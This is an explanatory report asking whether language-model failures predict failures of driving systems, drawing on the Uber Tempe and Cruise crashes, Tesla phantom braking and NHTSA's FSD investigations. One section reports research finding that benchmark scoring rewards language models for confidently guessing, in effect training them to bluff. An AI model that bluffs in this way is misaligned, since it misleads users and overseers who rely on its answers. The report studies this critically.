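# Do language model failures predict the failures of end-to-end driving and robot policies?

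## The claim and how to test it

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Further training turns it into a system such as ChatGPT that answers questions. These models sometimes make up facts, give wrong answers in a confident tone, or change an answer when the user rewords the question. Many cars and robots now run on neural networks that learn in a similar way, from recordings of people doing the task. These networks, called end-to-end policies, turn camera images and other sensor readings into a path or a movement. The older design, called a modular pipeline, uses separate programs to find the objects in a scene, predict where they will go and plan a route around them. Because end-to-end policies resemble language models, some people expect the two to fail in the same ways.

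Missy Cummings, an engineer who specialises in automation and a former senior safety adviser to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, made a forceful version of the argument in 2023. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she wrote that the software in self-driving cars rests on the same principles as ChatGPT. Both use statistics to guess what should come next, whether a word or a steering input, and both give heavy weight to the most recent words or actions. In her view, a car that brakes hard at a shadow on the road ahead, an error engineers call phantom braking, is making the same kind of guess as a search box that completes "now is the time" with "for all good men".

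She also wrote that a car can behave differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because the sun has moved, much as a chatbot's reply changes when a user reorders the words of a prompt. In her account, neither kind of system can assess whether its own estimate is good enough to act on. As her title suggests, she mostly used cars to draw conclusions about chatbots. If the two really share their principles, what researchers know about chatbots should also help to forecast what cars and robots will do.

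However, "statistical guessing" is broad enough to describe spam filters and weather forecasts, which also guess from past data. When Cummings explains how a car interprets a scene, she describes guesses based on labelled images of cars, pedestrians and trees. Her description fits one component of a modular pipeline, but it is a poor description of an end-to-end policy. How well the comparison with language models holds may therefore depend on which design the car uses.

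### One pedestrian, four designs

Suppose a woman is wheeling a bicycle along the pavement towards a crossing as a car approaches. The car should slow down. The designs differ in how they reach that decision, and in what an engineer can inspect afterwards if the car doesn't slow down.

In a modular pipeline, cameras and other sensors record the scene, and a localisation program places the car on a map that already marks the crossing. A perception program converts the sensor data into a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a speed. A prediction program estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The planner chooses a behaviour (give way) and works out a short path and speed profile, and a controller converts these into braking and steering. Some of these parts, especially perception, are usually neural networks. The system is modular because the parts pass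 explicit data to each other, which an engineer can read after a crash.

The design is also weak at those hand-offs. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke, E and colleagues, 2021) illustrates what goes wrong when engineers write the list of object classes by hand with the example of a pedestrian with a bicycle. If the list has only "pedestrian" and "cyclist", the perception program may label this person a "cyclist". The prediction program will then predict movement at cycling speed, and the planner will use that wrong prediction.

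An end-to-end policy feeds the same images into one network, or a chain of networks trained together, which outputs a path. In imitation learning, the most common form of training, the training program compares that path with what a human driver did in the recording and adjusts the whole network to reduce the difference. The network doesn't have to contain an explicit entry for "pedestrian". It may slow the car because of the woman, the painted stripes, or the car in front slowing down. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) calls the last of these a classic case of shortcut learning, in which the network decides whether to stop or go from the behaviour of surrounding drivers, whatever the actual reason for stopping. This shortcut works well until the woman reaches the crossing when there are no other cars around. An end-to-end network also doesn't have to operate the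 pedals. For example, Hawke and colleagues would keep a conventional controller to follow the path.

Mixed systems combine the two designs in quite different ways. *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024) describes an end-to-end network whose shared body feeds two "heads", one that outputs vehicle control and one that outputs the "sensing state", a model of the road users, lanes and obstacles around the car. The second head helps with training as well as inspection. A rare type of vehicle appears somewhere in the picture far more often than directly in the car's way, so a network that must label everything in view learns about it from many more examples. The same would apply to people wheeling bicycles.

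Another version leaves the network unchanged and checks its output. *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025), a safety analysis by NVIDIA engineers, places three components after the planner. A policy monitor estimates how uncertain the network is and how far the scene departs from its training data. A safety evaluator tests each proposed path against rules and physics. An arbitrator then picks the highest-confidence path that has passed both checks. If the network proposes to keep the car at its current speed past the crossing, the evaluator can reject that path because the car could not stop in time, whatever the network has registered about the woman. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes a commercial system with a similar division, in which fixed safety rules sit alongside learned components. *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*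 (Schwiger, 2026) reports that the company is adding a slower layer of contextual reasoning above the fast layer that computes trajectories.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is an end-to-end policy built from a vision-language model, which is related to the models behind chatbots and has already learned from text and captioned images to answer questions about pictures. Developers train it further on recordings that pair images and instructions with actions, until it can produce actions itself. Some VLAs express a movement as a string of tokens, the same units in which they write text, and others attach a separate module that produces a smooth path. Many can also write a reasoning trace first, such as "a person is approaching the crossing, so slow down". The same network produces the trace and the movement, but nothing in the basic design guarantees that they agree. Developers value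 VLAs for the general knowledge that comes with pretraining. Kannan (2026), who heads autonomy technology at the robotaxi developer Motional, hopes such models will bring more common-sense intuition to driving.

The kinship that Cummings described is therefore literal for a VLA but looser for other end-to-end policies. *AutoE2E* (2026), for example, presents an end-to-end system for driver assistance and robotaxis that uses no language. Such a network was never a language model that made up facts such as birthdays, so evidence about VLAs does not automatically apply to it.

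### Both sides of the industry argue from chatbots

The companies that build these systems have argued over the designs for years, and language models have served as evidence for both camps.

In a 2021 paper, Hawke and colleagues at Wayve, a London company, argued for end-to-end driving. They thought perception was already good enough and that the problems were in prediction and planning. A modular pipeline separates these two tasks even though each depends on the other, since whether a pedestrian steps out depends partly on whether the car slows. They also regarded hand-engineered behaviour planners as expert systems, which have a long record of brittleness. Their precedent was language, which hand-built layers of analysis had never captured adequately. GPT-3 had done much better by learning from data, and driving seemed to them about as complex. They acknowledged that a learned driver would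 still have to identify when its decisions were uncertain, and that engineers would need to distinguish failures that look identical from outside. For example, a car might run a red light because the network assigned the light to another lane or because bad weather hid it.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, explained in an October 2025 post why the company uses end-to-end learning. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reported on the post, and the blog qwagrox reproduced it. Elluswamy conceded that end-to-end learning was "by no means the consensus approach", and that modular systems may be easier to develop and debug at first. But he argued that human values are hard to write as code and easier to learn from data, and that nobody can say exactly where perception should stop and prediction begin. End-to-end training does not require defining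 that boundary, because the correction from a bad path reaches every part of the network.

Since then, companies on each side have claimed that the industry is converging on their approach. In February 2026, Wayve presented a funding round as a sign of convergence on end-to-end learning, in Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan's *UK self-driving firm Wayve secures $1.5B to deploy its global autonomy platform*. The following month, Agarwal, a director at General Motors, wrote in *Compound AI* that the industry was converging on mixed systems. The companies' predictions reflect what they are selling. Wayve's *Autonomy for any vehicle, anywhere* advertises software that can adapt to unexpected and unseen situations, whereas Cummings would lead a customer to expect nearly the opposite.

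The fullest published case for separate components comes from Amnon Shashua, chief executive of the Israeli driving-systems maker Mobileye, and his colleague Shai Shalev-Shwartz. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) gives constructed cases in which an end-to-end system needs exponentially more training examples than one with meaningful intermediate steps. After ChatGPT appeared, they added the analogy with language models. In *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2023), they called the end-to-end approach "neither necessary nor sufficient". They argued that regulators could not see how such a system trades speed against safety, that engineers could not fix one mistake without risking others, and that the failure rate did not look promising. As evidence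 for the last point, they said that even the most advanced language models often made embarrassing mistakes. They thus predicted the reliability of cars from the errors of chatbots, but offered no measurement to connect the two.

The next year, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz made a better argument, also based on chatbots. They pointed out that when ChatGPT is asked to multiply 3,456 by 3,678, it writes a short program and runs it. The most successful language product had become a mixed system, using ordinary code for the work it does best. They framed the choice as a trade-off between two kinds of error. Forcing a system to describe the world as a list of objects introduces bias, because the list may leave out something that matters. Letting one network learn everything introduces variance, meaning that it fits the examples it has had and does badly on new ones. A pure end-to-end design can reduce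 variance only with more data.

How much more is hard to say, but Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz worked through an example. Mobileye's target for driving without supervision is one critical failure in ten million hours, while public data on Tesla's software in 2024 suggested about one in ten hours. The example's fleet has already reached one in a million hours. It has a million cars, each driving an hour a day, and 1,000 equally rare situations cause all its failures, so it meets about one of them a day. A tenfold improvement means fixing 900 of these situations, which Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate would take around three years. Their own assumptions imply more than six years, because the fleet meets unfixed situations less and less often as engineers fix the others. The real tail of rare situations could take more or less time to fix, and they acknowledge that nobody knows its shape.

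In the latest version of their argument, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) go beyond analogy and propose a mechanism that language models and end-to-end driving would share. It requires situations with several right answers, of which the recording shows only one, and a long tail of rare situations. If a rare situation makes up a fraction p of the training data, its useful corrections to the network add up in proportion to pT after T examples. Meanwhile, common situations push the network in random directions, because one recorded driver went left where another went right. These pushes partly cancel, so their total grows only as √(T/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore p√(Td). The network learns the rare situation reliably only when T reaches roughly 1/(dp²), so a situation ten times rarer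 takes a hundred times as much data.

With a heavy enough tail, error falls as slowly as T to the power −0.1, which is about the rate Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua attribute to large language models. At that rate, cutting the error from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand takes 10²⁰ times more data. This figure depends heavily on the exponent. At −0.3, the same improvement would take about five million times more. The proof concerns a network with a single hidden layer and artificial data, and its extension to large networks is a conjecture. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add that none of this rules out end-to-end learning. Their proposal is still more definite than "both are statistical", because it predicts weakness in rare situations. It makes no particular prediction about errors in common ones, such as braking for shadows on an ordinary afternoon.

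### How language models go wrong

In text, a hallucination is a plausible but false statement. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and over ten trials it answered two or three, when the correct answer is one. Researchers call both errors hallucinations, although the birthday answer conflicts with facts outside the conversation and the letter count conflicts with the prompt itself. These trials date from May 2025, and a model that reasoned step by step already counted the letters correctly, so they illustrate the error but don't measure its rate in current systems.

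Some theorists use a narrower definition. *Innovation* (2026) builds on an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which a "fact" is anything that belongs to the source of the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. This definition is suitable for a theorem but would be useless for driving, where the right manoeuvre may not appear in any recording. For robots and self-driving cars, the workable counterpart is an output that conflicts with the physical scene, such as braking for a nonexistent obstacle or planning a path through a real one. Researchers call the second error an action hallucination.

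A system is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and overconfident if fewer are. A well-calibrated model can still be wrong often, as long as its confidence in those answers is low. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after the first stage of training and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. Separate experiments test whether a robot policy's confidence tracks its success.

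Brittleness is a large drop in performance after a small input change that should not matter. So Cummings's reordered prompt is an example only if the new order does not change the prompt's meaning. Similarly, a car that drives differently when the sun is low may be right to do so.

Why do language models hallucinate at all? The answer in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* begins with the statistics of training. Assume that every sentence in the training text is true. Now set up a sorting test, with a mixture of half true sentences and half random errors, and ask which are which. Any language model can serve as the sorter: count a sentence as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. A model that produced only valid sentences, in realistic proportions, would do well at this. It follows that a model which sorts badly must also produce errors, and Kalai and colleagues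 prove the inequality

err ≥ 2 × err(sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err(sorting) is the share of the test it gets wrong. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the threshold. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The usual training objective keeps δ small too, because a miscalibrated model could lower its training loss by rescaling its probabilities. The main remaining term is err(sorting). If a birthday appears nowhere in the training text, no method of sorting beats chance, and the model must sometimes produce a false date.

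They can also estimate how often the model will make errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has just finished this stage should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts that appear once is a good guide to how many never appear. A finished product can still avoid hallucinating. For example, a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be a poor model of language.

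The second part of the explanation is about why later training doesn't teach models to say "I don't know" as often as it should. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score this way. Developers who tune their models to do well on these tests are in effect training them to bluff. The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target in each question. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

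The proof supplies only part of the shared principle that Cummings needs, even though it doesn't depend on next-word prediction or any particular type of network. The birthday result is about arbitrary facts that are missing from the data and can't be inferred from any pattern. The woman with the bicycle is in the camera image, so a network that misses her has made an error more like the miscounted Ds, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to a model that is poor at the task. The argument about test scores is also hard to apply to driving, because a moving car can't decline to act the way a student can leave a question blank. Stopping has its own dangers, and Cummings herself describes stopped robotaxis blocking junctions and emergency vehicles. The nearest equivalent to a blank answer is the simpler system that Hawke and colleagues wanted, which would take over and bring the car to a safe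 halt when the learned driver has no clear decision.

### Four checks

Even in language models, a confident false statement can have many causes. Besides arbitrary facts and poor models, Kalai and colleagues list problems that no computer could solve in reasonable time, prompts unlike anything in training, and falsehoods in the training text.

In driving, too, the same failure can have different causes. The failure table in Pitale and colleagues lists phantom pedestrians twice. In one row the cause is quantization, which means storing a network's numbers at lower precision so that it fits on the car's computer. In the other it is thin training data, which leads the network to treat an unfamiliar input as the nearest familiar thing. A passenger couldn't tell the two apart, but the first calls for uncertainty estimates tuned to the low-precision network, and the second for detection of unfamiliar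 inputs. The table rests on expert judgement about a reference design rather than a count of real incidents, but the argument doesn't depend on such a count. A stray radar echo can also make a car brake for nothing, even if no neural network is involved.

So a resemblance is where the inquiry starts. Four checks, applied to each case, show how much of the claim survives.

The first test is whether the symptom is the same. If fog hides the woman and the car hits her, the car has failed badly, but its software has not, strictly speaking, hallucinated, because the information never reached it. If the cameras record her clearly and the planned path still runs through her, the failure is much more like that of a chatbot that contradicts its prompt.

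The next step is to find the cause, which usually takes an experiment. Researchers change the suspected cause and see whether the failure changes too. For instance, they might run the same images through the network at full precision, or remove the car in front from a simulated scene to find out whether the policy was copying it. Finding the cause is easier in a modular system, where a log may show whether the perception program ever listed the woman, than in an end-to-end policy, where researchers often have to infer it.

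The forecast check tests whether scores on language tests predict physical performance. A fair version scores several models on questions about text or images, has each one drive or handle objects, and compares the rankings. The physical test should be closed-loop, meaning that the policy's actions affect what happens next, because an open-loop test only compares the policy's output with a recording. Language scores could pass this check without any shared cause if larger networks did better at everything, and they would still be useful to a buyer. Average scores on either the language or the physical tests can mislead. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a fallen motorcyclist in the road. That scene is so rare that a system that always fails in it loses almost nothing in its average score.

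The last check is to compare end-to-end systems with modular ones, which people who draw the analogy tend to skip. If cars with separate components brake for shadows about as often as cars with end-to-end policies, then phantom braking is weak evidence of anything that end-to-end policies share with chatbots. The cause might be the sensors, the difficulty of the road, or learned perception, which both designs use. Some of Cummings's own evidence may come from cars that were not end-to-end. Hundreds of the phantom-braking complaints against Tesla that she cites date from 2022, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua wrote in September 2023 that Tesla had recently indicated it would adopt an end-to-end network.

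## Modular driving systems with the same symptoms

Four crashes of cars with modular driving systems are unusually well documented. One involved an Uber test car, and three involved robotaxis from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors.

### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, the Uber car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examined a playback of the car's sensor data. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists each change in the label the software gave her and in the path it predicted for her:

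| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's way |
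| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its way |

The car's radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) detected her more than three seconds before she became visible on the car's video, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB traced this to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The labels mattered because the software used them to assign goals. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The software predicted movement from an object's goal and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions every time the label changed, leaving a single position from which it couldn't calculate speed or direction. Although the log held several seconds of evidence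 that something was crossing the road, the planner received it as a succession of new objects that were either standing still or moving along the next lane.

The software did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber's limits allowed. It then held back any braking for one second. Uber called this pause "action suppression" and had added it out of concern that false alarms would make the car brake violently. So engineers were already worried about phantom braking in a modular car in 2018, and their precaution used up most of the time left. After the pause, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph. The software did not brake hard merely to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

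The string of wrong labels looks a lot like DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays, because both systems kept giving incompatible answers to a question that had not changed. The labels may have come from a neural network, although the NTSB described only the inputs and outputs of the labelling and did not identify the method. But the rule that discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions was ordinary programming, and even a sensible language model could not have made up for it.

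After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and removed the one-second pause. Uber then ran the revised software on the sensor data from the crash, and reported that the software labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. This is close to an experiment that can establish a cause, but Uber had also changed the labelling and other things, so the result doesn't show how much the lost positions mattered by themselves. Uber also reported no increase in false-alarm braking without the pause, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

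The software was also only part of the cause. In its final report, the NTSB found that the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact if she had been watching the road. Uber had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors, and its system avoided her in 17 of them, which suggests that a much simpler program able to brake on its own might have saved her.

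### Three Cruise crashes

The best description of Cruise's software comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that the company hired after its most serious crash. Cruise (2024) filed the analysis with California's utilities regulator, with many passages blacked out. Exponent divided the software into sensing, perception, prediction and planning. It called the prediction model "end-to-end", although the model was only one part of this modular pipeline. The model was a neural network that took in tracked objects and the surrounding scene and produced the objects' likely paths, which a separate planner used to choose the car's own path. Exponent examined the software of October 2023, but in its reports on the two earlier crashes, Cruise also attributed them to predictions about other vehicles.

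Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the earliest of the three crashes, on 3 June 2022. A Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic as another car approached at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise's software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and a safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard. The other driver went straight on and hit the Cruise car, which had stopped in the junction.

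Cummings gave a harsher account in IEEE Spectrum. Citing a report by the car safety expert Michael Woon, she wrote that the oncoming car could not physically have turned at that speed. A rough calculation supports her. At 40 mph, a car cornering at 0.8 g, which is near the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road, needs a turning radius of about 40 metres. Most city corners are far tighter. But the driver could have braked first, so whether the turn was possible depends on how much road was left before the corner. Cruise maintained that its software had chosen the less dangerous of two risks, and the police put most of the fault on the speeding driver.

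If Cummings is right, the software predicted an impossible movement, which is close to an action hallucination except that the movement was another car's. The crash is also a rare example of braking for a nonexistent danger where the cause is known. The oncoming car was real, not a shadow or other phantom object, and by Cruise's account the software had detected its lane and speed. Its error was to predict that a driver in a right-turn lane would turn right. Cruise counted one such event in 123,560 driverless left turns of this type, but very few of those turns can have involved a speeding car in the wrong lane, so the failure rate in that situation could be far higher.

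On 23 March 2023, another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to Cummings, Cruise attributed the crash to a model that guessed where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected lidar data showing the correct position. This would closely resemble a chatbot contradicting its own prompt. However, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) gives a different explanation and does not mention the bus's length or rejected lidar data. The software detected both halves of the bus as the bus pulled out from a stop, but the rear half then hid the front half from view. When the bus slowed, the software kept predicting that the hidden front was moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

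The recall report is the better source for the mechanism, since Cruise had the logs and was reporting formally to its regulator. But in both accounts, the system gave more weight to an expectation about how buses are built or move than to what its sensors had measured about this one.

They have different implications for prevention, though. Cummings used the crash to illustrate model drift, where a model becomes outdated as the world changes, for example when a fleet moves to a city with different buses. Cruise traced the fault to a software release from ten weeks before the crash, and had corrected it in all the affected cars two days after the crash. That sounds more like a bug in an update than an outdated model.

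Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive at the time, wrote in a blog post quoted by The Robot Report that the crash had required a unique combination of the vehicles' positions, the car's speed and the timing of the bus's braking. Simulations suggested it was extremely unlikely to happen again "even under very similar conditions". Vogt meant this as reassurance, but it also fairly describes brittleness, because the car would apparently have braked normally if it had approached the same bus a little differently.

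The most serious crash happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

This time the software had labelled the pedestrian correctly and tracked her for about 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. It had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but the planner only checked whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way. After the Nissan hit her, the tracking became intermittent. The Cruise car braked a quarter of a second before it hit her, because it had detected that the space ahead was occupied.

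At the moment of impact, the front of the car hid her body from the lidar sensors, except for a raised leg bent out towards the next lane. The collision classifier used the most recent tracking data, which placed her beside the car, so it recorded a side impact. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but after a side impact it was supposed to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but because of a map error, the software did not accept its position as a suitable place to stop. The car moved off again about a twentieth of a second after coming to rest. Her legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, but the car stopped only when its software detected that one wheel was turning out of step with the others.

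Exponent ruled out an unstable label, like the one in Tempe, as a cause of the dragging, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a motor vehicle in the same way as a pedestrian. The dragging resulted instead from the pedestrian's recorded position. Exponent also found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed, so the parts seem to have done what Cruise designed them to do. Cruise wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which covered 950 vehicles, that the problem could arise after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground, and that its updated software would have kept the car still.

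*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in Exponent's analysis and the accompanying law firm's report, and shows that some of the trouble started before the impact. The car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because its learned prediction model calculated that she would be gone by the time it arrived. She did clear the lane, but then got stuck in front of the Nissan. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, called the prediction of her position "brittle" because the software didn't treat the situation as dangerous either when she stopped in traffic or when the Nissan hit her. The software responded too little to an important change, which differs from the brittleness of a chatbot whose answers change too much when a prompt is reworded.

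It is less clear whether a better driver would have avoided her. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her by braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane, but it began to brake about half a second later. Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. People need longer than 0.78 seconds to react, though a computer driver is supposed to be faster. This doesn't excuse the second movement, since Exponent accepted that an attentive human would not have driven on without finding out what the car had hit.

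### Phantom braking came before Tesla's end-to-end planner

Unlike these single crashes, phantom braking is a pattern of complaints. It is Cummings's main example of a failure that cars and chatbots share. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) listed 354 complaints among about 416,000 cars, with no reported crashes or injuries. NHTSA had received 758 complaints by 4 May, when it wrote to Tesla to request data (NHTSA, 2022).

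That is about one complaint for every 550 cars. It is not a failure rate, because some owners may have complained twice, others will not have complained at all, and news of a federal investigation can prompt more complaints. In a later summary of the case, NHTSA described the typical complaint as a loss of 10 to 20 mph at highway speed. The drivers were using Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, or the more extensive Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features.

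Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe Tesla's move to an end-to-end network as still a plan in September 2023, sixteen months after the letter with the 758 complaints. The cars in those complaints therefore had a planner separate from their perception networks, and many of the drivers were using little more than cruise control. So the best-known example used to compare driving systems with chatbots comes from modular software. End-to-end planners may brake for no reason as often or more often, but evidence for that would have to come from later versions, including those in NHTSA's later investigations of Full Self-Driving.

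NHTSA also opened an investigation into hard braking by Cruise's robotaxis in December 2022. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, Cruise acknowledged that unexpected braking could increase the risk of a close-following driver hitting the car from behind. Some of this braking may have been for real hazards. Still, Cruise's cars carried lidar, so it is hard to attribute the whole problem to cameras.

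Crash statistics are harder to interpret than they look. Cummings wrote in IEEE Spectrum that self-driving cars seem to have rear-end collisions at about twice the rate of human drivers. Cummings's keynote talk *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI* grouped Californian crash data from 2022 and 2023 under perception, planning, unexpected actions by others, and being struck from behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, not counting the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind.

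One would expect these figures if self-driving cars often brake for nothing, but also if they brake for good reasons, only earlier or harder than the driver behind is used to. To tell which, someone would have to check the logs to see what each car was braking for. The crash categories in Cummings's talk aren't enough to tell either, since a crash filed under "struck from behind" may have started with an error in perception or planning.

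### Is learned perception the common cause?

Both designs use learned perception, which could explain why modular cars show these symptoms too. Researchers can test part of this idea by feeding a planner false information.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) tested perception failures in a traffic simulator. The paper borrows the word "hallucination" from psychology, while also referring to language models, and defines it as a perception failure in which a system registers something that isn't there as forcefully as if it were real. The simulated cars had to cross a busy street at a junction without traffic lights while the software corrupted their perception in one of six ways: adding phantom objects or wrong labels, removing real objects, blanking out a whole region, delaying the information, shifting objects' positions in a straight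 line, or shifting them by an angle. In more than 18,000 runs, delays and shifted positions were among the errors that significantly increased the risk of collision.

Neither of these has an obvious counterpart in a chatbot. If accurate information about a pedestrian reaches a car half a second late, none of it is made up. Delays and missing objects don't really fit the paper's own definition of a hallucination either. The possible causes that Nascimento and colleagues list include neural networks that generalise poorly, but also overloaded processors, misaligned cameras and an insect on a lens. A car can therefore "hallucinate" in their sense without any fault in a learned component. Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, the experiment can show how dangerous an error is at this junction, but not how often real cars make it.

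Perception errors also can't account for all the crashes. The Cruise car that stopped in the junction had detected the oncoming car but mispredicted what it would do. The one that hit the bus had detected it too. In Tempe, perception did fail, but Uber's rules for handling labels turned an unstable label into a useless prediction. The October 2023 crash is the only one in which poor information about a person's position led directly to the wrong manoeuvre, and even then the car would not have moved without a map error and a badly chosen response.

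Unjustified expectations explain more of what happened. Uber's software predicted that objects in a lane would follow the lane, and Cruise's predicted that a car in a turning lane would turn and a moving bus would keep moving. These are reasonable guesses about what usually happens, and the cars relied on them even when the measurements indicated otherwise. Cummings has a point here, because a language model that produces a plausible birthday is also relying on what is usual. But Uber's engineers wrote their expectations as rules, while at least some of Cruise's later came from a trained network. If rules and networks can both fail this way, the weakness doesn't depend on end-to-end training, or on any training. An end-to-end policy also has to predict what other road users will do, so it will probably have a similar problem.

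Overconfidence is the hardest of the three language-model failures to find in these cases. The published accounts of the crashes give labels and predicted paths but no probabilities, so nobody can check the calibration. They do show that the cars acted without hesitation, but the networks themselves may have been well calibrated. Suppose a classifier gives "vehicle" a probability of 40% and "other" 38%, and a moment later the numbers are reversed. These probabilities show that the classifier is uncertain, but if the next program receives only the top label, it gets a firm answer that keeps changing, much as Uber's planner did. The overconfidence would then come from the hand-off between the programs, a fault that an end-to-end policy could in principle avoid.

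## Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility and at red lights

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers, brakes and accelerates on most roads, but Tesla sells it as driver assistance, so the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. Tesla replaced FSD's modular planner with an end-to-end network while customers were using the software. In principle, comparing crashes before and after the change could show which failures came with the new design. NHTSA is investigating FSD's crashes in glare, fog and dust, and separately its behaviour at red lights and in the wrong lanes.

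### What changed in version 12

Tesla wrote in its release notes for version 12 that a single end-to-end network, trained on millions of video clips, had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets. Employees began testing it in late November 2023, and the first customers received it early in 2024. Highway driving stayed on the older software until late 2024 at the earliest, so for much of that year a car could switch between the two designs during a single trip.

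Neither these notes nor Elluswamy's later post on end-to-end learning gives much technical detail. Tesla has not published the network's architecture or explained how much hand-written code remains around it. It also hasn't published scores that would allow a comparison with language models, so the forecast check can't be applied here. The car's screen shows the colour of traffic lights, so some part of the software produces an explicit label for them. Outsiders don't know whether the planned path depends on that label. If it does, FSD is closer to a mixed system than Tesla's description suggests.

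Two years after the change, NHTSA was asking about the same things. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it asked for FSD's "theory of operation" and how FSD resolves conflicts between its map and what the cameras show. Tesla may have answered fully, but companies can ask the agency to keep technical answers confidential.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened the visibility investigation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 as a preliminary evaluation, an early stage of a defect inquiry. According to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), four Teslas had crashed after entering sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another injured someone. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million cars.

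On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a step it must take before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), raises the number of cars to 3,203,754 and the number of crashes to nine, still with one death. It also lists six more recent incidents for review. Tesla told investigators that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so the true number may be higher.

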